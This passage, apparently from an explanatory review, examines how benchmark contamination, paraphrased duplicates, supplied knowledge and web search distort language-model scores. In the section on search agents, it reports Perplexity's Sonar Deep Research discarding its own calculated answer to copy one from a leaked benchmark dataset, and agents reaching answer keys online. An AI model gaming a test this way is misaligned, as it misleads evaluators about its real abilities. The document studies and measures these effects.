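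The boundaries between these kinds aren't always clear. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a borderline example from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems with its own training set. In the test problem, Emil is 19, and at 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In the training problem, Diane is 16, and at 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both ask for the sum of the other two people's ages now. The answers are 50 and 47, so a model can't reuse the training answer, but it can reuse the method. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this is contamination.

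Exact copies can get in when developers collect web pages or code repositories that include a benchmark and its solutions. Semantic duplicates can get in without a leak. HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, asks for a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n. CodeAlpaca, a training set that an OpenAI model wrote, contains the same exercise in different words, and Yang and colleagues found rephrased versions of 21 HumanEval problems in it. Some of these are probably coincidence, since anyone who writes thousands of programming exercises will eventually include that one.

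### How a filter misses a paraphrase

Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, usually by looking for sequences of words, called n-grams, that appear in both. GPT-3's developers treated a shared run of 13 consecutive words as contamination. A filter using this rule removes any training text that shares such a run with a test question.

The spear problem begins, "A laboratory tests a sample from a wooden spear and finds a quarter of the proportion in living wood." This sentence has 19 words, so it contains seven runs of 13 consecutive words. The first goes from "A" to "quarter" and the last from "a wooden" to "wood". A web page with this sentence shares all seven, so the filter removes it.

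Now suppose the page says, "A lab examines a piece of a wooden spear and measures a quarter of the proportion found in living wood." The longest run the two sentences share is "a quarter of the proportion", only five words, so the page stays in the training data. Just replacing "spear" with "club" would also have kept the page in, because all seven 13-word runs contain "spear". A longer question gets past the filter as long as the rewording leaves no 13 words in a row unchanged.

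Searching for shorter runs of matching words would catch more paraphrases but also flag more unrelated text. Yang and colleagues show two algebra questions about different theorems that share the answer options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True", which is enough to trigger a filter that looks for 10-word matches.

To see how much paraphrasing could raise a score, they had a language model reword benchmark questions until the filter no longer flagged them, then trained small models on the reworded questions. The scores of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023, rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark from the first section. The score of CodeLlama 13B, its programming counterpart, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 then scored 67.0%. These are worst cases because the training was so heavy. On MMLU,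 for example, the models trained on the entire reworded test 16 times, which would be very unlikely to happen by accident.

Yang and colleagues also built a better filter, which finds the training texts closest in meaning to each question and uses GPT-4 to check whether they match. It recognised nearly all the paraphrases they tried. But they searched only small samples of real training sets, and nobody yet knew how common such duplicates were across all of a model's training data.

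### What was in Olmo 3's training data

Most developers keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its Olmo models. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the data for Olmo 3. They looked for duplicates of four benchmarks:

- **MBPP:** short Python exercises.
- **CodeForces:** problems from programming competitions.
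- **MuSR:** long murder mysteries in which the model must name the killer.
- **ZebraLogic:** logic puzzles solved by filling in a grid.

The researchers took 1% of the pretraining text and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. A separate model turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, the researchers took the 100 closest texts from each of five datasets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each text was a duplicate of the problem, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked those that Flash had judged to be duplicates.

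All the MBPP problems had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. The definition of a duplicate is generous, since it includes harder training tasks that contain the test problem and tasks that supply its key idea. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers do all the time. A duplicate of a problem like this mostly means that the problem is routine.

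The judge's errors matter because a single wrong match is enough to mark a problem as contaminated. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that the researchers had labeled as not duplicates. That error rate can't explain the MBPP result, since about 40% of the close matches there were duplicates. The 76% figure for CodeForces is less certain because its problems had only a few duplicates each on average. The researchers call both figures lower bounds because the judge also missed some real duplicates and the search covered only a small part of the pretraining text.

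Standard filters would have removed few of these duplicates. GPT-3's 13-word rule caught 6.1% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs. Together, all the methods the researchers tried caught 10.9% and 0.6%.

The Olmo team had filtered its data with a tool described in its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). It concentrated on midtraining, a stage after the main pretraining, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of training. But Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic benchmark's 1,000 puzzles, word for word, in the data for reinforcement learning, a still later stage in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. The Olmo team has since fixed the mistake. An earlier draft of Spiesberger and colleagues' paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), gives the share as 70%, but that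 figure holds only for grids of 4×4 or larger.

The copies seem to have raised the score only slightly. Olmo 3 got 18% on ZebraLogic after its first round of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples). It reached 28.4% after a second round whose data contained no copies, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning on data that included copies of half the test. So the copies account for at most 4.5 points.

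### Why holding questions back may not help

To measure the effect of duplicates directly, Spiesberger and colleagues split three of the benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, together with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. Then they tested it on the original questions from both halves. The table gives the share of correct answers, with a range where they tried several ways of rewriting the questions.

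| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: seen half | Exact copies: unseen half | Semantic duplicates: seen half | Semantic duplicates: unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% |

On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points both on questions it had seen and on questions it had not. Evaluators often hold some questions back, or compare scores on leaked and unleaked questions as testing bodies do, and treat equal scores as reassuring, but these checks can miss a leak. With the most heavily altered duplicates, the model scored 87.5% and 87.9% on the two halves of MuSR, so an evaluator would see almost no gap even though both scores had risen by more than 20 points.

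The training set contained no duplicates of the unseen half, only other murder mysteries of the same design, so the gain there comes from practice on the task. That gain counts as inflation if people take the score as a measure of reasoning about evidence in general, but not if they take it as a measure of skill at solving new MuSR mysteries.

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. For MuSR, their related benchmark was True Detective, another set of mysteries, where the model stayed at about 28%. Guessing gives about 24%, so True Detective may have been too hard for Olmo 3 to show improvement. They also trained the model on the non-duplicate Olmo texts closest to the MuSR questions, and the score barely changed. But the Olmo data they searched contained nothing resembling a MuSR mystery, so this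 control doesn't separate the effect of duplicates from the effect of ordinary practice on similar mysteries. The score also depended on which model wrote the solutions used in training. In a shorter run, exact copies with solutions by Opus 4.5 raised the score to 87.1%, while copies with solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini raised it to 82.5%.

On ZebraLogic, however, reworded puzzles brought almost no gain, and the most heavily rewritten ones lowered scores by almost nine points. The researchers suspect that these puzzles and their solutions had become too different from the originals. About half of the "unseen" puzzles were also in Olmo 3's earlier training, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

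On MBPP, exact copies raised the score on the seen half by 16.6 points and on the unseen half by only 2.4, which looks like memorisation. Semantic duplicates seemed to raise the seen half by 8.7 points and the unseen half by 7.2, but each gain is less than two standard errors and could be chance. They also raised the score on HumanEval, a related benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. If that holds up, the model learned something deeper about programming.

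Fine-tuning only on duplicates exaggerates what happens in practice, so the researchers also tested a smaller proportion. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test problem. They mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary training data at that rate, with four for each of 125 questions. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen questions than the same models trained without duplicates. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

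Four duplicates of each question per 10,000 training examples may be realistic for MBPP, which consists of stock exercises, but that rate is probably too high for most benchmarks. The search found no natural duplicates of MuSR questions, for example. Duplicating 125 of them at that rate made one training example in 20 a MuSR mystery. The experiment shows that a modest share of duplicates can raise scores on unseen questions, but it doesn't show that this has happened to any particular benchmark.

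### Asking a model to finish the question

Outsiders who can't see the training data can only test the finished model. One test is to give it the beginning of a test question and see whether it can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and counted how often it reproduced the remaining 40% exactly.

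Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model from Alibaba, managed this for 54.6% of the problems, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. In one case, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. The maths model also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly when given only 60% of the text, which reasoning alone could not reliably achieve.

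The researchers ran the same test on LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, and neither model completed any of them. This makes it unlikely that Qwen is just good at guessing how maths questions end. But models can guess some endings when they see more of the question. With 80% of the text showing, Qwen completed 5 of 30 problems from a competition held after its release, and Llama completed 3. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often models complete questions they can't have seen.

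The contamination seems to have misled other researchers. Several groups had found that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when reinforcement learning rewarded its answers at random. Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, and the model improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. They conclude that random rewards had helped the model recall answers it had already memorized. That is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more ways than being new.

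A positive result is good evidence that a model has seen the text of a question, but it doesn't show how much of the score depends on that, since the model might have solved many of the problems anyway. A negative result shows only that the model can't recite the question when prompted this way. It may have seen the question too few times to memorise it. Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained on paraphrases won't complete the original wording either, and in their experiments such models scored above 80%.

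### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

Another test compares a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. The training data can't include questions published after that date. LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems with their release dates, and some models did clearly worse on problems released after their cutoff. Researchers have often interpreted such a decline as a sign that the older problems leaked into training.

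Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) show in *Test of Time* that the decline depends on how the questions are written. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write questions from maths and physics papers spanning 26 months, each requiring more than five steps of reasoning. They checked the questions by hand and kept 1,643, which they gave to eight models from four developers, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025. Scores rose after the cutoff by 2.2 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 3.8. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models' results as independent although the models answered the same questions.

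The researchers then blanked out words in the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three of the models to fill them in. This time scores fell after the cutoff, but only by 0.7 to 2.3 points. Each abstract had five blanks, so if about half the papers came after the cutoff, chance alone would produce differences of around two points. The drop was clearer on an older collection of papers, where three other models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points.

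Rewriting had a similar effect elsewhere. When o4-mini reworded 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear decline. On questions about news events from Wikipedia, GPT-4o mini's decline shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0. News is a poor test of contamination, however, because a model can't know about events after its cutoff, so its scores would fall even if no test question had leaked.

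Zhang and colleagues think that rewriting hides the source from the model. To test this, they took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier Olmo model, and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced its response to each question. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions and 17.5% of the generated ones. Some of that difference is expected, since an abstract with five blanks is still mostly the same text as the paper.

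The 1,643 questions were new, so the models' training data could have included the papers behind them but not the questions. The flat scores therefore suggest that training on a paper helped little with a multi-step question based on it. They don't show that the papers were missing from the training data.

Similar scores on old and new questions rule out a large advantage from memory on the old ones only if both sets are equally hard, and here they may not have been. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier. If those questions were, say, five points easier, they would hide a five-point advantage from memory on the earlier ones. Lower scores on the later questions would be just as ambiguous, because harder questions could also cause them.

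Comparing scores on questions from before and after the training cutoff can't reveal practice on the same task either. Training on MuSR duplicates helped Olmo 3 just as much with mysteries it hadn't seen, and would presumably help with mysteries written next year, so scores on both sets of questions would rise together. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. If a model improves on the main benchmark but not on the related one, it has probably learned the main benchmark more than the skill.

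## What happens when the model is given the knowledge it needs?

An evaluator who can't find out what a model was trained on can instead give every model the facts a question requires in the prompt, which is the closest model testing gets to an open-book exam. If a model still fails, missing facts are no longer the obvious explanation.

The fullest version of this design asks each question under four conditions. For the spear problem from the first section, they might look like this:

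| Condition | What the model receives besides the question |
|---|---|
| Question only | Nothing |
| Concepts | The half-life of carbon-14, and the rule for averaging the proportions in a mixture |
| Relevant documents | A paper on radioactive decay and a paper on contaminated samples |
| All documents | The same two papers, plus papers on tree rings and on the history of varnish |

Evaluators then subtract the score in one condition from the score in another. The gain from the first condition to the second should show how much not knowing the concepts lowers the model's score. The drop from concepts to relevant documents should show the effect of having to find the concepts in a text. The further drop with all documents is the effect of distraction. Evaluators count errors that remain when the model has the concepts as reasoning failures.

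### DeR2 and its four scores

*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) applies this design in DeR2, a benchmark built by ByteDance and the research community M-A-P. They recruited 81 doctoral students from leading Chinese universities. Each student took a theoretical paper from 2023 to 2025 in their own field, wrote a question with a checkable answer, listed the concepts needed to solve it, and wrote a worked solution.

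The students then tried the question on a model with no internet access, such as DeepSeek-R1. They kept the question only if the model failed three times without help. When given the concepts, the model normally had to succeed at least once and fail at least once in three attempts, which showed that the question was solvable but not easy.

The students chose documents from the source paper's references. They included at least one document covering each concept, and several on the same topic that contained none of the concepts. No document was allowed to contain the answer. Each question has 6.5 documents on average. Reviewers checked everything and repeated the tests.

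The researchers ran 14 models, mostly from 2025, twice in each condition. Another model graded each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, so the scores are shares of the available marks.

| | Question only | Concepts | Relevant documents | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 83.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 80.9 | 68.3 | 53.7 |
| Average of 14 models | 55.9 | 75.4 | 62.9 | 51.2 |

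Subtracting gives:

| | Gain from concepts | Loss from having to find them | Loss from irrelevant documents | Marks still lost with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.0 | 12.4 | 0.3 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7 | 12.6 | 14.6 | 19.1 |
| Average of 14 models | 19.5 | 12.5 | 11.7 | 24.6 |

An evaluator who used only the "all documents" condition could overestimate how much better GPT-5.2 reasons than Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 leads by 17.4 points in that condition, but by only 2.9 points when the prompt includes the concepts. The two models lose almost the same amount when they have to find the concepts themselves. Irrelevant documents account for 14.3 points of the lead, because they lower Gemini 3 Pro's score a lot and GPT-5.2's hardly at all.

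Small differences in these tables mean little. Gemini 3 Flash scored 64.8 with the relevant documents and 66.0 when irrelevant ones were added, but the irrelevant documents probably didn't help. With all the documents, Flash also scored 12.3 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, a larger model, so something in the set-up may have lowered Pro's score.

### What the subtraction assumes

The losses always add up, because each is measured from the score left after the previous one. For GPT-5.2, 83.8 − 12.4 − 0.3 has to equal 71.1. The matching total is therefore not evidence that each loss measures what its name suggests.

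The first doubt is about how the students chose the questions. The ByteDance researchers describe them as unsolvable without the concepts, yet the 14 models earned more than half the marks when given only the question. Three failures by one model are weak evidence that a question can't be solved without the concepts. A model with a 50% chance of solving a question fails three times in a row one time in eight, and the filter keeps the question when that happens. Later models may also know more or have trained on the source papers.

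The filter also builds in a gain from concepts, since a typical question qualified because the model went from no successes in three attempts to one or two when given the concepts. The average gain of 19.5 points would probably be smaller on questions not selected this way.

The loss from having to find the concepts depends on memory as well as reading, so a model that remembered more would show a smaller loss even if it read no better. A version of GPT-5.2 that never opened the documents would score 65.8 with or without them, which is 18.0 points below its score when given the concepts. The real GPT-5.2 lost 12.4 points, so having the documents raised its score by only 5.6 points, compared with 18.0 for being given the concepts. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gains were 4.1 and 16.7 points.

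The researchers also had a judging model count how many of the listed concepts five of the models used in their written reasoning. On average, the models used 28% of the concepts when given only the question, 28% with the relevant documents, and 69% with the list of concepts. The documents apparently did little to change which concepts the models used, although scores rose by 6.5 points. If every concept on the list is necessary, it is odd that models could earn over half the marks with about a quarter of them. Either many questions have other solutions, or the judging model missed some concepts. The marking scheme may also favour the "concepts" condition, because it rewards using the necessary concepts as well as answering correctly.

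### When documents make things worse

Twelve of the 14 models scored lower with all the documents than with the question only, and Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by 10.5 points. The ByteDance researchers think that documents make a model abandon a line of reasoning from memory that would have worked, without giving it a reliable replacement.

That may be right, but other things changed along with the documents. In the document conditions, the prompt instructions were to open one file at a time, decide when enough had been read, and not guess. The software also removed the middle of long texts, keeping only the first and last 15,000 characters. In one question about a black hole, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the derivation was missing from its copy of a paper, used a formula from a later section that described a simpler case, and got the answer wrong. The researchers attribute the error to the model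 ignoring a condition in the question, which it did, but the missing pages may also have contributed.

A better comparison would include irrelevant text of the same length as the relevant text. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) made this comparison in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, using four openly available models and questions each model had previously answered wrongly from memory. The models received no documents, irrelevant passages, partial evidence or complete evidence. The irrelevant and partial versions were within 10% of the length of the complete one.

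The irrelevant documents changed how often some models answered at all. Google's Gemma 4 declined to answer 8.5% of the time with no documents and 57.8% of the time with irrelevant ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano almost never declined in either case. Every conversation without documents already contained a wrong answer, but only three quarters of those with irrelevant documents did. That difference could explain at most about 23 points of Gemma's 49-point rise.

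This suggests another way documents can lower a score. A model that would have remembered the answer may decline to give it because the documents don't contain it. DeR2's four categories of error don't include declining to answer, so we can't tell how much this lowered scores there.

Pagadala and colleagues also found that an earlier mistake can keep a model from using correct evidence. Nemotron's accuracy was 16.1 points lower when the conversation already contained a confident wrong answer from it, even though the passages it was given contained the right one.

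The effect of distracting documents also depends on which ones the evaluator chooses. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* uses documents on the same topic that lack the needed concepts. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), accuracy varied with the type of distracting document, even though their number and length stayed similar. Models performed fairly well with outdated documents and worse with other kinds. Gemini 3 Pro's loss of 14.6 points is therefore specific to DeR2's documents and could be larger or smaller with others.

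### Facts that give away the method

Some concepts are plain facts, such as the half-life of carbon-14, while others reveal most of the solution. The hard part of the spear problem is noticing that the sample is a mixture, and a model that sees the rule for mixtures in its prompt will probably notice this.

Some of DeR2's concepts also supply part of the method. For the black hole question, they include the equation to solve and the value of a constant. For a question about how long a learning algorithm takes to run, the six concepts describe the algorithm's steps in order. A model given these lists still has to work out the answer, but it has much less planning to do. The gain from concepts therefore overstates how much knowledge the model lacked, and the marks it still loses understate how often it would fail to find a method on its own.

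Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, tried to give a model facts without the method for solving the problem. In their framework, KRUX, a model first reasons about a question. DeepSeek-R1 then extracts general statements, called knowledge ingredients, from that reasoning and leaves out details specific to the question. The tested model receives these statements along with the question.

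On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, ingredients from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B from 35.3% to 47.2% and Llama 3.1 8B from 28.1% to 43.6%. Li and colleagues also trained versions of both models on worked examples of reasoning. Those versions scored 36% to 42% without the ingredients, so the ingredients helped the original models more than the extra training did. The trained versions reached 52% to 55% when they were given the ingredients too.

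Li and colleagues conclude that retrieving relevant knowledge from a model's weights is a critical bottleneck in scientific reasoning. The DeR2 researchers put more emphasis on models that have the right concepts but fail to apply them correctly. The results are compatible, because supplying knowledge helped a lot in both studies but still left many errors. Qwen missed 53% of the GPQA questions even with DeepSeek-R1's ingredients, over four times as many as it gained from having them. Some of those errors may not be reasoning failures, because DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning could have been wrong or incomplete. Li and colleagues also tested much smaller models than most of those in DeR2.

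The ingredients may contain hints too. The researchers checked ingredients from 300 pieces of reasoning by hand and found no leaked answers, but one of their published examples may contain one. The question asks which of four structures is not involved in a gene therapy, and one ingredient from Qwen's reasoning is that the therapy does not involve R-loops, one of the four options.

Li and colleagues' other checks are weaker than they seem. They gave models ingredients from the models' own reasoning and found that scores barely changed. But if those ingredients leaked an answer, it would be the one the model had already given, so its score would stay the same anyway. When they mixed each question's ingredients with those from five other questions on the same subject, Qwen's gain on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 9.8 points to 5.9. The question's own ingredients were still in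 the prompt, along with any hints in them, so this mainly shows that unneeded facts can distract a model. Li and colleagues do acknowledge that key facts may narrow the search for a solution even when the model already knows them.

### Knowing a fact and thinking of it

Another part of the study shows how hard it is to separate recall from reasoning. Li and colleagues had trained one version of Qwen on maths alone. When quizzed directly on facts that this version had used while answering GPQA questions, it and the original Qwen scored about the same, at 73.0% and 72.3%. Yet on MMLU-Pro, the original scored 63.7% when given ingredients from the maths-trained version's reasoning, compared with 59.0% when given ingredients from its own.

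The original model had apparently learned most of these facts but didn't produce them when they were needed. Similarly, many students know how mixtures work but don't think of it when they read about a varnished spear. A gain from supplied knowledge can therefore mean that a model lacked the fact or that it failed to identify the fact as relevant, and identifying relevant facts is arguably part of reasoning.

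The researchers also collected 1,260 questions that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini answered wrongly when allowed little thinking and correctly when allowed more. Because the model's weights were the same both times, they treat these as questions that require reasoning. Human judges attributed 90% of a sample of the failures to insufficient reasoning. But if longer thinking also helps a model recall what it knows, some of the questions may instead depend on facts that are hard to recall.

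*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark from November, gives models the relevant knowledge separately from the explanation of how to apply it. Its questions cover three levels of application, and some come in matched sets that require the same knowledge. Eight models first received statements of the knowledge and then statements of how to apply it. With the knowledge alone, seven of the eight scored between 83% and 100% at the middle level. At the highest level, all eight scored between 62.7% and 94.3%, and the application statements added 2.9 to 15.3 points. An evaluator can therefore measure how much the method helps, whereas DeR2's concepts combine the method with the facts. The strongest model had little room to improve, though.

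Supplying the facts greatly improves a model's answers when a question needs little else, just as a book helps students most with recall. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked 34 models for lists, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a choreography award in certain years. Without extended thinking, no model scored above 37% on a measure that penalises both missing and invented entries, but every model improved greatly when given the Wikipedia page that contains the answer. This shows that the models could pick out and organise facts, which is much easier than deriving an answer that no document contains.

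*Knowledge before Reasoning* (2026) reports an even larger effect for classifying enzymes. Giving the models the relevant knowledge multiplied their scores at the most detailed level by roughly 5 to 70, depending on the model. With that knowledge, the five models' confidence intervals overlapped so heavily that their scores could barely be used to rank them.

### Familiar names still help

Even when the prompt contains the whole answer, what a model learned in training still affects its score. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) measured how much familiar content helps models reason about a text in the prompt. The test used the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known topics, such as the Apollo programme, with 12 questions on each. An AI model drafted the questions and answers, and the 15 people who checked them had to intervene in almost half of the pairs.

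Each article then got ten fictitious versions with invented names, dates and numbers. Rules kept the timelines in order and made the totals add up. In one version, a place called Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and a council forms in 1949, and the model must work out how many years lie between the two events. This takes the same kind of subtraction as in the real article, but no model can remember the answer.

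Over all the questions, the nine models lost between 1.3 and 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of them, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, a small drop in accuracy but a large increase in its error rate, from 4.3% to 7.7%. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, all nine models did significantly worse, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. The largest drop was 15.7 points, for the small model Olmo 3 7B Instruct, on questions whose answers changed and that called for inferences other than arithmetic or working with dates.

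Models don't seem to be ignoring the text and reciting what they remember, because only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers on those reasoning questions matched the real-world fact. An invented name might give a model nothing to remember, so Tighidet and colleagues also tested four of the models on text that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate was again only about 2% to 3%. Memory could still help less directly with the real articles, for example by letting a model confirm an answer it had worked out.

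Unfamiliar names also seem to make a text harder for models to read. On questions whose answers were stated outright in the document and changed with the names, all nine models again scored lower on the fictitious versions, by 1.9 to 9.3 points, so the effect is not confined to reasoning. Extra thinking didn't remove it. The open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 3.1, 4.4 and 4.4 points lower on the fictitious texts at low, medium and high effort.

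Some of the drop could come from mistakes in replacing names or numbers, which affect only the fictitious versions. One audit found subtle problems in about 1.4% of the questions, which the researchers corrected. Any remaining mistakes could matter because the overall gaps are only 1.3 to 5.3 points, but they don't explain the larger drops on reasoning questions as easily.

DeR2's documents are real papers on real topics. If familiarity helps with these papers as it does with Wikipedia articles, a model that already knows the field will use them more easily, and its smaller loss will look like better reading.

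## What does a score mean when the model can search the web?

When a model can search the web, the model rather than the evaluator chooses which documents it reads. Researchers call such a model a search agent, or a deep research agent if it searches for many rounds and combines what it finds. The model reasons, then writes a search query, and software returns links with short extracts. The model may then request one of the pages, and the software adds its text to the prompt. This loop repeats until the model answers or reaches its limit on steps or tokens.

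For the spear problem from the first section, an agent might look up the half-life of carbon-14 and then find a laboratory's page on samples contaminated with old carbon. But it might also search for the question itself and find a copy of the benchmark that includes the answer. Some copies are on Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets. Questions also appear as examples in papers, on study websites and in forum discussions. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) named this problem and defines it as finding clues to an answer in material derived from the test itself.

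This definition separates the answer key from ordinary sources. The laboratory's page would exist without the benchmark, and an agent that finds it and applies it to the spear has done research. The copy exists only because of the benchmark, and being able to find it doesn't help an agent answer a question nobody has set before.

The laboratory manual from the first section, which contains a full solution to the spear problem, is harder to classify. It isn't derived from the benchmark, so reading it isn't search-time contamination, but an agent that finds the answer there hasn't reasoned its way to it. The agent deserves the mark if the benchmark is meant to measure research skill, but the mark is misleading if the benchmark is meant to measure reasoning about decay.

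### How often agents find the answers

Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-written questions; SimpleQA, which asks for short facts; and GPQA, the science questions from the previous section. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face URL containing the benchmark's name. That happened for about 3.4% of questions in HLE, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA. In one case, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research calculated an answer, found a different one in the dataset and gave the dataset's answer.

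The agents did better on the contaminated HLE questions than on the others, but those questions could have been easier. The researchers therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the contaminated questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Since these questions make up only 3.4% of HLE, the drop changes the overall score by about half a point at most.

Checking web addresses is crude. For HLE, the program looked for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete", and it could not spot a copy on any other site. In another experiment, HLE and SimpleQA scores also fell when the agents could see only pages dated before the benchmark's release, which suggests that copies on other sites may matter. The date limit probably removed some copies or discussions of the test, but it must also have removed ordinary new pages.

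Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined page contents as well. They mainly tested Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, on six medical benchmarks, and looked for three kinds of leak. In a metadata leak, a search returned a link to a site known for hosting datasets or exam questions, which they detected from the address. In a question-context leak, the agent opened a page with the question's wording or source passage but not the answer. They detected this by measuring the longest stretch of text shared by the page and the question. In an explicit answer leak, the page gave the answer too, and they used another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to judge whether it did.

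MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, was the worst affected. The agent found answers online for 507 of its 2,089 questions, or 24%. It scored 72.5% without search and 87.3% with it. Wang and colleagues' breakdown implies scores of about 95% on the 507 leaked questions and 85% on the rest. If the two groups were equally hard, leaks accounted for about 2.5 of the 15 points that search added. But the leaked questions may have been harder than average, because an agent that is stuck keeps searching and has more chances to find the answer key. In that case, leaks added more than 2.5 points.

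Wang and colleagues also report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4% on a set of 149 HLE questions. They seem to have compared the score on the whole set (24.8%) with the score on the questions without any leak (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, so copying can account for at most two of those four points.

A high leak rate doesn't necessarily mean an inflated score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with search and 97% without it.

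Another agent, Valyu, appears to search curated sources such as the PubMed database of medical research. It found none of the MedQA answers, but it had a leak rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. Whether this should count as a leak is debatable, because a doctor would want such an agent to find the study that answers a medical question. But finding that study spoils a test of whether the agent can interpret evidence.

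*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. Five agents tried to reach benchmark material in 2.1% to 11.2% of their runs. When the researchers blocked access to that material, overall scores fell by 0.1 to 5.1 points. Agents-A1 fell the most, from 63.4% to 58.3%, which put it behind the researchers' own agent at 61.6%. They don't report how often their own agent tried to reach benchmark material. Their filter also blocks some GitHub repositories, so part of the drop could come from losing legitimate sources.

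### Searching for an answer or checking a guess

An agent that never sees a leaked answer may already know the answer and use the web only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) looked for this in three ways.

Without search tools, MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four attempts. This way of counting is generous, since a model with a one-in-seven chance on every attempt would reach about 46%, but the score is still high for a benchmark meant to require browsing. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without search.

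Next, they let six models search a fixed library after removing every document that supported the right answer. The models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search. The researchers conclude that agents use search to confirm their guesses and do worse when nothing confirms them. But it can also be sensible to drop a guess that no document supports. Gemma 4 declined to answer far more often when Pagadala and colleagues gave it irrelevant passages, and the same caution may explain part of the drop here.

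The researchers also traced the source of each search query. More than half of the queries were built on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. This isn't necessarily a fault, because people who search well also follow hunches. More worryingly, when agents did retrieve evidence for the right answer, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

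The researchers wrote 335 questions to test agents on things they could not already know. Each question depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the benchmark. They chose obscure facts, from sources such as sports databases and lists of software flaws, and dropped any question that one of three testers could solve within half an hour.

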